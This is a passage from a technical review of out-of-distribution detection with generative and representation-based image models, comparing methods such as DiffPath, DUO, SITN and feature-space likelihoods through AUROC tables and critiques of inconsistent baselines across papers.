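More unusually, the diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the ID data. With one model trained on the faces in CelebA, DiffPath-6D averaged 0.931 over twelve pairs of datasets, though the ID set in most pairs was not faces. It averaged 0.850 with an ImageNet model and 0.501 with an untrained network. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses only about 100 images to describe each new ID dataset, with two path statistics from a CelebA model.

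The approach works only if the path's shape varies from input to input. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary flow-matching models carry OOD inputs along straight paths that look the same as valid ones. Running DiffPath on the paper's scientific datasets also required training new diffusion models, because no ready-made ones existed.

### How strongly the network reacts

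Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, score an input by how widely these candidates vary. For an ideal denoiser D and noise of variance σ², an identity gives their covariance without any sampling:

Cov[x | xₜ] = σ² · ∇D(xₜ)

If a small change to the noisy image changes the denoised image a lot, many different clean images could have produced the noisy one. EigenScore measures this uncertainty with the covariance matrix of the possible clean images given the noisy one. It adds up the matrix's largest eigenvalues, which measure the uncertainty along its main directions, and flags images with high totals as out-of-distribution.

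DUO, which Javid and colleagues published in November 2026, takes a similar measurement inside the network. It adds noise to the image, nudges the result back and forth along 32 random directions, and records how the activations of one layer respond. The sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses is the sensitivity score. DUO then combines it with the denoising error:

S(x) = γ · z_R(x) + (1 − γ) · z_J(x)

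Here z_R is the denoising error and z_J is the sensitivity, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images. Images with high S count as OOD.

DUO chooses the layer and the weight γ without OOD data. It rotates and flips ID images and treats the altered copies as stand-ins for OOD inputs. It then picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals, and sets γ from how far each score shifts. Like the background ratio, this method relies on a guess about what OOD inputs look like, but the guess has less influence here because it is used only to choose settings, not to train a model.

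### Easy images give small errors

Denoising error can be lower on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones, just as the likelihood can be higher. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the error is larger on OOD inputs on average, but their inequality compares two denoisers on the same OOD data. It implies that a denoiser trained on photographs restores house numbers worse than one trained on house numbers. For detection, the photograph denoiser must instead restore house numbers worse than it restores photographs.

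The missing term appears in the earlier decomposition by Javid and colleagues, whose authors include Shoushtari. For ideal denoisers,

E_OOD[error] − E_ID[error] = (difficulty of OOD data − difficulty of ID data) + mismatch

Here, a dataset's difficulty is the error its own best denoiser makes on it, and the mismatch is the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs on OOD inputs.

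To estimate the terms, the researchers trained a second denoiser on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers were easier to denoise than images from either CIFAR dataset, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. Denoising error alone therefore still favored the simpler images, scoring 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. A rough estimate for Glow's likelihood showed the same pattern, with the mismatch on SVHN offsetting about a quarter of the entropy difference.

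In a second example from the paper, the ranking inverts even though the OOD data are no simpler within their own sheet than the ID data are within theirs. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which ID sheet an input came from, so the denoiser predicts a point near the middle, which is close to the original input if it was OOD but far from it if it was ID. Under light noise, the denoiser predicts a point on the correct sheet, and the ranking returns to normal.

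The table shows two cases calculated from the paper's formulas. The unit is the squared distance from an ID sheet to the middle. The table leaves out variation along the sheets, which is the same for ID and OOD inputs.

| Distance between ID sheets, in noise standard deviations | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Uncertainty, ID | Uncertainty, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

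The uncertainty is higher for OOD inputs in both rows, and the paper proves that this holds at every noise level. But the difference is tiny with heavy noise, so DUO measures sensitivity only at low and medium noise.

The theorem depends on where the OOD data lie. If the third sheet lay well outside the other two, the denoiser would confidently assign its points to the nearer ID sheet, and their uncertainty would be lower than that of ID inputs. But their denoising error would be large, so a combined score could still detect them. In the earlier Gaussian example, where OOD inputs are a shrunken copy of the ID data, the ideal denoiser reacts equally strongly to every input, so uncertainty can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. The typicality test separates them almost perfectly.

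Path statistics can also invert. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Shoushtari and colleagues found that SVHN images had smaller noise estimates than CIFAR-10 images, and that these estimates changed less, so a rule that flags high values would fail. Li and colleagues instead claim that OOD inputs consistently have higher path energy. Their detector does not depend on this claim, because it measures the distance to ID reference values and so also reacts to unusually low energy.

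### Testing whether the noise looks like noise

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter and colleagues, May 2026) presents SITN, a method that uses a flow to map an image to a vector z of D coordinates. If the flow is perfect, the coordinates of an ID image's z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, enough to run a statistical test on a single image.

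The first test checks whether the coordinates, taken together, follow the bell curve. SITN sorts them from smallest to largest, z₍₁₎ to z₍D₎, and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic:

S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The statistic grows when the coordinates have the wrong average, spread or shape.

Sorting discards the order of the coordinates, so a second test looks for patterns in it. SITN splits z into waves of different frequencies and computes the standard deviation of their power divided by the mean:

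S_CV = σ_PSD / μ_PSD

For pure noise this ratio is about 1. A pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. If the coordinates alternated between +1 and −1, all the power would fall on one frequency and the ratio would be about 55. That vector has length exactly √D, so it would pass the typicality test on ‖z‖.

The two statistics have different scales, so SITN converts each to its rank among held-out ID images, as a number between 0 and 1, and takes the larger rank as the detection score.

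| ID → OOD | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

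All four scores come from the same flows. Unlike most corrections, SITN does almost as well as the plain likelihood where the likelihood already works, and it does better on every other pair. On nineteen kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood and 0.78 for density of states. Its worst result was 0.60, for altered contrast. The likelihood was better at detecting added Gaussian noise, scoring 1.00 to SITN's 0.91.

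The paper also tried two older scores on these pairs. A correction based on PNG file size fell to 0.077 on CelebA → SVHN. WAIC, which penalises disagreement within an ensemble, scored 0.332 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, because the ensemble's five flow-matching models disagreed no more on SVHN's house numbers than on CIFAR-10's photographs.

SITN comes with a bound on false alarms. It uses half of n held-out ID images to compute the ranks and the other half to set the threshold. For a target rate α, the true rate is then at most

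α + 4·√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of held-out images. With 5,000 held-out images, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, this guarantees only a rate below 19.6%. The middle term looks unnecessary. It covers errors in the ranks, but those errors affect held-out and new images alike. Without it, and ignoring ties, the bound is 7.7%. In the paper's experiment the measured rate followed the target closely. A guarantee of this kind is available for any score, as the conformal method of Bates and colleagues showed, so it is no reason to prefer SITN.

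The reason the test works is less clear than the paper suggests. If a flow maps ID data perfectly to Gaussian noise, adding a fixed random rotation of the noise space keeps the mapping perfect and leaves every image's likelihood unchanged. But the rotation would spread a regular pattern across all coordinates, where neither statistic would detect it. SITN therefore relies on how trained networks behave, because theory alone does not guarantee that OOD images map to visibly patterned noise.

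The paper's pictures support this reading. Some images leave a checkerboard pattern in the noise, and large plain backgrounds leave visible patches. CIFAR-10's own images with plain backgrounds also leave these patches, and SITN then wrongly flags them as out-of-distribution. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the network architecture.

DiffPath seems to depend on the opposite behaviour. Heng and colleagues found that diffusion models turn even unfamiliar kinds of image into approximately Gaussian noise, and they rely on this to use one model for many datasets. Both findings can hold if the noise keeps small patterns that a test on thousands of coordinates can detect. Heng and colleagues did notice features of the original image in some of the final noise.

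### Twelve pairs

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with twelve other detectors, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the ID set and the other three as OOD sets. The table shows the diffusion-model scores that illustrate the main approaches.

| ID → OOD | Plain likelihood | Reconstruction | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
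| CelebA → CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 → CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
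| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Typicality averaged 0.701 and WAIC 0.698, both computed from Glow. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, the corrections computed from a single flow stayed near chance. Outlier exposure reached 0.849, but it needed a large collection of web images. EigenScore and DUO scored slightly higher without outliers. In the reverse direction, the best score in the table was only 0.657.

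DUO scored an AUROC of 0.544 on CIFAR-100 → CelebA, which is close to chance. Each figure is based on 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02. The low score is partly due to the choice of γ. Denoising error alone scored 0.697 on this pair and sensitivity alone scored 0.501, but choosing γ on the rotated copies gave sensitivity about two thirds of the weight.

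The researchers also tested a variant that uses one real OOD dataset to choose the layer and the noise levels. It raised the average to 0.920, which they take as a sign that better selection would help. But the entire gain came from pairs where the dataset used for selection was also the OOD test set, including CIFAR-100 → CelebA, which rose to 0.769. The average over the other eight pairs did not improve. Other methods that depend on a guess about the outliers have the same limitation.

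DUO is also fast for a method of this type. It takes 197 network evaluations and 0.28 seconds per image on one A100 graphics card. DiffPath needs only ten evaluations but takes about as long, 0.29 seconds, because it has to run them one after another. Reconstruction takes 3.62 seconds, EigenScore 9.48 and LMD 190.85.

### Blur, cropping and other clues

DiffPath-6D separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999, but almost all of this apparent success came from blur rather than content. DiffPath's ImageNet model accepts images of 64 × 64 pixels. CIFAR-10's photographs are 32 × 32 and become blurry when enlarged, while CelebA's are larger than 64 × 64 and stay sharp when shrunk. To make both sets equally blurry, Heng and colleagues shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both to 64 × 64. The AUROC fell to 0.502, and the average over twelve pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

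Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger images for the same reason. This prevents the difference in blur but still leaves one dataset resized and the other not. DUO's additional experiments suggest that some scores can detect the resizing too. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, two sets of similar photographs in their original size, DiffPath scored 0.554. Against TinyImageNet, whose photographs are originally 64 × 64, it scored 0.993. The difference in content is far too small to explain this jump, so traces of resizing are a likely cause. DUO also did better against TinyImageNet than against CIFAR-100, though by much less (0.952 and 0.876).

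### The same baseline in three papers

Reported results for older methods vary so much between papers that they are hard to use as a reference. The table compares three methods on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the dataset pair that appears most often.

| Method | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's plain likelihood | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.046 |
| Reconstruction (Graham and colleagues) | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.085 |
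| Inpainting (LMD) | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.046 |

Reconstruction error detects out-of-distribution data nearly perfectly in one paper and ranks it almost completely backwards in another. Differences in implementation could explain some of the gap, since plain denoising error scored 0.148 in DUO's own experiments. A reader who saw only one of these columns would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one method.

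The plain likelihood scores in DUO's comparison are especially suspect. On SVHN → CIFAR-10 the plain likelihood scored 0.635, but Heng and colleagues measured 0.990 with a diffusion model and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.980 with a flow. It also shows no strong inversion on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, where nearly everyone else finds one. On the nine pairs that Heng and colleagues also tested, the two papers' averages are similar, 0.618 and 0.652, but Heng and colleagues' average combines near-perfect results with severe failures. By their figures, the plain likelihood matches DUO when SVHN is the ID set, averaging 0.994 against 0.995, so DUO's lead would come only from the other pairs.

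*Geometry over Density* reports 0.937 for its own method and below 0.6 for most rivals, but its main table uses rivals trained on CIFAR-10 even where SVHN or CelebA is the ID set. The likelihood from a CIFAR-10 model doesn't show how well a model trained on CelebA would detect images that are not faces. The DiffPath row is an exception, because it repeats the figures that Heng and colleagues published for their CelebA model. The paper's text and tables also give different results for its own method on CIFAR-10 → SVHN (0.881 and 0.951).

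### What the standard pairs measure

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, asked how much a detector has to understand about images to do well on these datasets. They replaced the deep network with a linear model, which predicts each pixel value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. For ID images, the prediction errors should be uncorrelated with each other. To check this for a new image, they compute

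Q = d · Σₗ ρ̂ₗ²

where d is the number of pixel values and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between prediction errors l positions apart. They include only distances that correspond to moving straight down the image, and flag high values of Q. The idea resembles SITN's second test, six years earlier and without a flow.

| ID → OOD | Linear model, likelihood | Linear model, correlation test | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
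| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.671 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.986 |

On the four pairs that both papers tested, the linear model and SITN score within 0.01 of each other, although each SITN flow took about 20 hours to train. The papers may have prepared the images differently, so the match could be partly luck. The linear model's results still show that a method can do well on these pairs by measuring how neighbouring pixels relate, without recognising a face or a digit. Its likelihood also shows the usual inversion on SVHN, so the inversion does not require a deep network.

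Wang and colleagues therefore built benchmarks in which the ID and OOD images differ in content but not in texture. One pairs CIFAR-10 as the ID set with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, leaving out the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, such as vehicles and most animals. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of web images. On this benchmark, the linear correlation test fell to 0.60, and the version based on a deep autoregressive model scored 0.58. Applying the linear test to what a VAE failed to reconstruct raised the score to 0.84, so a generative model can contribute information about content.

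In another test, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures of two ImageNet classes as the OOD data and blends of the two as the ID data. The plain likelihood did much better here than on the standard pairs, and the correlation test no longer consistently came out ahead. They conclude that unsupervised detectors may have to suit the particular problem. They also note that detectors sometimes should respond to texture. X-rays from two hospitals can differ in fine detail that misleads a diagnostic model, and a detector that ignored such detail would miss the shift.

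## Does the likelihood work when it is computed on learned features?

A density model of pixels can do well on the standard pairs by capturing texture alone. To make the likelihood respond to content, one can keep the threshold rule and apply it to an image's representation E(x), the few hundred to few thousand features that a pretrained encoder E computes from the image x. With a density model trained on ID representations, the rule becomes

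flag x as OOD if log p(E(x)) < λ

In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP flow to its features. Flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA reached AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, SVHN no longer had the higher average likelihood, but the AUROC was only 0.73. Each image had 1,792 features, more than half as many as its 3,072 pixel values, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

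The entropy identity suggests one reason features help. A classifier's encoder places images of the same class close together, which lowers the entropy of the ID representations. Training does not group unfamiliar images in the same way, so their representations are less likely to have lower entropy than the ID ones.

The encoder also discards information as well as changing coordinates, but the density still depends on the coordinates it produces. Järve and colleagues proved that the plain likelihood is optimal when the OOD data are uniform, and they hypothesise that some transformation always makes them uniform. For continuous data, a map built from the conditional cumulative distribution functions of the OOD distribution does this. An encoder trained without OOD data can make them nearly uniform only by luck.

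### Classifier scores as density estimates

The main alternatives to the likelihood on learned features come from research on classifiers. A classifier computes a representation z, then computes one number per class, the logit fₖ(z), and converts the logits into class probabilities.

| Score | What it measures | Needs class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Highest class probability | Yes |
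| Energy | log Σₖ exp fₖ(z) | Yes |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the features | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th nearest ID representation | No |
| Residual | Length of the part of z outside the directions in which ID representations vary most | No |
| ViM | The residual combined with the logits | Yes |

Järve and colleagues describe the energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores as stand-ins for a density estimate. Suppose the k-th nearest of n ID representations lies at distance r from the test input's representation. A ball of radius r around the test input then contains a share k/n of the data, and its volume is proportional to rᵈ in d dimensions. Dividing the share by the volume gives a density estimate whose logarithm is a constant minus d · log r, so ranking inputs from nearest to farthest is the same as ranking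 them from highest to lowest estimated density.

The Mahalanobis distance is nearly a log-likelihood too. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, model the features as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, with a shared covariance. The log-density is then, up to a constant,

log Σₖ exp(−½ dₖ²)

where dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k. The usual score keeps only the nearest class, so it replaces the sum with its largest term. The two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 nats for ten classes. Morteza and Li tested the full sum on six OOD datasets, and it made no practical difference. The average AUROC was 0.932 for both scores on CIFAR-10 and 0.827 for both on CIFAR-100.

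The energy score is harder to justify as a log-likelihood. *ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo et al., 2024) writes the density of class k as exp(fₖ(z))/Φₖ, where the constant Φₖ makes the density integrate to 1. If the classes are equally common, the energy score matches the log-density only when Φₖ is the same for every class. Ordinary training does not ensure that the logits describe a density, because adding the same function of z to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

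A one-dimensional example, adapted from Morteza and Li, shows that scores computed from a classifier's logits can disagree sharply with the density of its features. Suppose two equally likely classes have a normally distributed feature z, with means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1. The logits 2z − 2 and −2z − 2 give exactly the right class probabilities. The energy score rises from 2 at z = 2 to 10 at z = 6, which ranks z = 6 as more in-distribution even though the density there is about 3,000 times lower. The maximum softmax probability also ranks z = 6 above z = 2. It drops to 0.5 at z = 0, although the density there is less than four times lower than at z = 2.

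If many successful scores approximate a density, a strong density model trained on the same features might do better than any of them. Two papers from 2025 tested this and got different results.

### Strong results with one encoder

Ding and colleagues (April 2025) used ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet, as the ID set. The OOD sets were textures, plants and animals (iNaturalist), assorted web photographs (OpenImage-O), and a harder set called ImageNet-O. They trained a diffusion model on each encoder's representations and computed the likelihood with the probability-flow equation. In a second version, they gave the diffusion model the class that the classifier predicted and computed the likelihood conditional on that class.

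The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD sets. The first six encoders were trained on labelled images and the last three on unlabelled images. The version of Residual used here needs no classifier.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Likelihood, with labels | ViM, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
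| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
| ResNet50d | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.909 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 | – | – |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 | – | – |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | – | – |

With ViT, the likelihood clearly beats the other label-free scores, with an FPR95 of 23% compared with 39% for nearest neighbours. With labels, it leads ViM by only 0.9635 to 0.9623. Ding and colleagues feature ViT because it had the highest average performance of all their encoders. With DINOv2, the likelihood leads by less than 0.001, and with each of the other seven encoders it is the worst of the three label-free scores.

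Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method does poorly on convolutional encoders, such as RepVGG, ResNet50d and BiT. They suggest that these encoders' longer representations may require a larger density model, and note that their features are skewed because the networks set negative values to zero. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the likelihood scores only 0.829 on DeiT, compared with 0.952 on ViT, even though both encoders have the same transformer architecture and 768 features.

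The choice of encoder affects detection far more than the choice of score. Changing the encoder moves the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.31, while the three label-free scores never differ by more than 0.065 on the same encoder. The inversion returns with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The likelihood's AUROC against iNaturalist is 0.414, and nearest neighbours and Residual also fall below 0.5.

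A test on tissue images, with healthy tissue as the ID set and tumours as the OOD set, shows the same dependence. On an encoder trained on pathology images, the likelihood reached 0.894, slightly above the 0.884 for nearest neighbours. On a second pathology encoder, it reached 0.815, below the 0.853 for nearest neighbours. On DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, it reached only 0.613, and no other score did better.

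### Weak results on ImageNet-200

Järve and colleagues (August 2025) used ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, and the OpenOOD benchmark. They compared their likelihood with six detectors picked for their high rankings on that benchmark, all using the same encoder. They also fitted a single Gaussian with a separate variance for each feature and no correlations between features.

| ID set and difficulty of OOD sets | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Best of the six rivals | Single Gaussian |
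|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.837 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood comes close to the best methods. Against SVHN it reaches 0.933, so the well-known inversion, in which SVHN images get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, disappears. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the likelihood is little better than chance on near-OOD images, and the single Gaussian does much better.

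The same diffusion model can produce a better score. For each of the classifier's five most likely classes, Järve and colleagues measure how well the model predicts heavy noise given that class, then check how clearly one class stands out. On ImageNet-200, this score reached 0.809 for near-OOD images and 0.857 for far-OOD images. It uses the classifier's predictions, which may explain part of its advantage. Conditioning the likelihood itself on the class lowered its scores slightly, to 0.500 and 0.607.

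### Why the two results differ

The ViT in the first paper was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, whereas the small ResNet-18 was trained only on the ID set's own classes. But a weak encoder does not fully explain the failure, because nearest neighbours reached 0.816 and 0.932 on the same ResNet-18 features. The features therefore contained information that the likelihood did not capture.

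Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes, or that they trained it poorly. A lack of capacity would explain why the likelihood does worse than nearest neighbours, but not why it does worse than a Gaussian with one mean and one variance per feature. A large number of classes doesn't rule out good results either, since Ding and colleagues got them with a thousand classes after about twelve minutes of training.

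Overfitting is another possible cause of poor detection. Järve and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs, and on CIFAR-100 the test images ended up with visibly lower likelihoods than the training images. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained Glow on a ResNet-18's features for CIFAR-10, and the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.961 after the first epoch to 0.844 after a thousand. Stopping early does not always help, though. In one of Järve and colleagues' runs, the likelihoods of ID and OOD inputs still overlapped almost completely after 59 epochs and separated only later.

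The length of the feature vectors may matter more than any of these. Classifiers tend to produce longer vectors for images they classify confidently. Cook and colleagues found that a flow can give a very long vector a low likelihood, even when the vector comes from a perfect picture of a familiar object. Unfamiliar images probably tend to have shorter vectors, which can place them in denser regions, much as smooth images have high likelihoods in pixel space. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the flow made a large difference.

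| ID → OOD | Encoder | Original features | Features of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.577 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-1K → iNaturalist | ResNet-50 | 0.498 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet-1K → Textures | ResNet-50 | 0.870 | 0.982 |

The ImageNet figures for the original features resemble those from ImageNet-200, where the likelihood also did best on textures and was close to chance on some other sets. Järve and colleagues rescaled each feature separately, so the feature vectors of different images can still differ in length. They still reached 0.865 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, far above the 0.577 in the table, so length can't account for everything. Testing their diffusion model on vectors of length 1 would be an easy way to measure how much length matters.

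Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the rescaling adjustable by replacing z with z/‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves z unchanged and β = 1 gives every vector length 1. The map is invertible for every β except 1, so it loses no information, yet the Mahalanobis score's detection results change with β, and the best value differs between encoders. This is a practical example of Le Lan and Dinh's coordinate argument.

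### Does a better fit detect better?

How well a density model fits pixels barely predicts how well it detects OOD inputs. Ding and colleagues report the opposite for features. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2's representations, choosing the depths, learning rates and training lengths at random. The models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ID data also detected OOD inputs better. If that held in general, one could choose a density model without any OOD data.

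Cook and colleagues found no such rule. Their AUROC peaked long before the held-out likelihood did, and the likelihood of the OOD images rose along with that of the ID images, so they trained for only one epoch in their main experiments. They also compared three kinds of flow on the same features. Residual Flow, which they describe as an excellent density estimator, scored 0.803 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while the simpler RealNVP scored 0.863.

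Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, except on ImageNet-200. CIFAR-10 also looks like an exception in their results. A mixture of Gaussians can fit any data at least as well as a single Gaussian, but their mixture scored 0.629 on near-OOD images, while their single Gaussian scored 0.692.

These results are compatible if the relationship depends on the encoder. Ding and colleagues show it for one large encoder trained without labels. Relying on the relationship for a small classifier's features would be risky, because the contrary evidence comes from features of that kind.

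### How much of the work does the encoder do?

For someone who has a generative model of images, a more basic objection is that this method does not use that model's log p(x). It takes the likelihood from a new density model trained on another network's output, so good results support the threshold rule but do not show that an image generator can detect unfamiliar images by itself. Kim and Yoon's noise method, by contrast, keeps the original flow's likelihood as the final score and uses an encoder only to set the noise.

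The density model needs no labels for the ID images, but the method is not entirely label-free because ViT learned its features from labelled images. The thousands of categories in ImageNet-21K probably include many objects and species similar to those in the OOD sets. An encoder that has already learned to tell such things apart has an advantage over a density model trained only on ID pixels.

The extra computation is a smaller concern. Ding and colleagues' density model scores about 1,500 representations per second on one graphics card. Someone who runs a classifier already has an encoder and only needs to add the density model.

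*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that detection performance depends mostly on the encoder. The paper fits one Gaussian to all the ID representations, without labels, and scores inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from its mean. Because there is only one mean, this gives the same ranking as the Gaussian's log-likelihood, so the method is the plain likelihood with about the simplest density model possible. The paper compares it with ReSCOPED, a score that uses the gradient and curvature of a diffusion model's log-density. The encoders are three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The table averages the results for ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard and NINCO, the two near-OOD sets that Järve and colleagues also used.

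| Encoder | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

A single Gaussian on the large encoder scores higher than every method Järve and colleagues tested on ResNet-18, whether their own or a rival, including the diffusion likelihood, which scored 0.522. The choice of density model matters less as the encoder grows. However, a larger encoder does not improve detection for every kind of shift. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Gaussian's score rises from 0.864 with the small encoder to 0.970 with the large one, but against SVHN it falls from 0.997 to 0.983.

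### What an encoder leaves out

If an encoder gives two images the same representation, no density model trained on its representations can tell them apart. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, looked for such cases by training the same kind of diffusion model on representations from three encoders. One of them was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The ID set was CIFAR-10, and the OOD sets were SVHN, CIFAR-100, and a set of CIFAR-10 images with fifteen kinds of corruption.

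| Encoder and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, likelihood | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2, likelihood | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50, likelihood | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

With the likelihood, each encoder beats the others on a different shift. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's 0.569 to features that barely change when an image is damaged. The nearest-neighbour score of 0.867 suggests that this is only part of the reason, because that score would be impossible if the features didn't reflect the damage. Nearest neighbours beat the likelihood in seven of the nine comparisons and don't require training a density model.

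Choosing an encoder therefore requires some idea of the shift, or a way to predict each encoder's strengths from ID data. Bhuyan proposes blurring ID images, adding noise and measuring how far the likelihood drops. This ranked six detectors in the same order as their success on the damaged photographs, though the test damage included similar blur and noise. Cook and colleagues found that, across 80 ImageNet classifiers, detection of textures was better where images of the same class had more similar features (a correlation of 0.72). Janiak and colleagues predict the Mahalanobis score's performance from the local intrinsic dimension of the ID features and how quickly their variance within each class falls off from one direction to the next. Cook's and Janiak's predictors need class labels but no OOD data.

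Bhuyan's own detector uses all three encoders. It converts each likelihood to its rank among held-out ID images and takes the lowest rank, so a low rank from one encoder is enough to flag an input. Its AUROCs on the three OOD sets are 0.951, 0.942 and 0.963. These are about 0.02 below the best encoder for each set, but no single encoder does well on all three.

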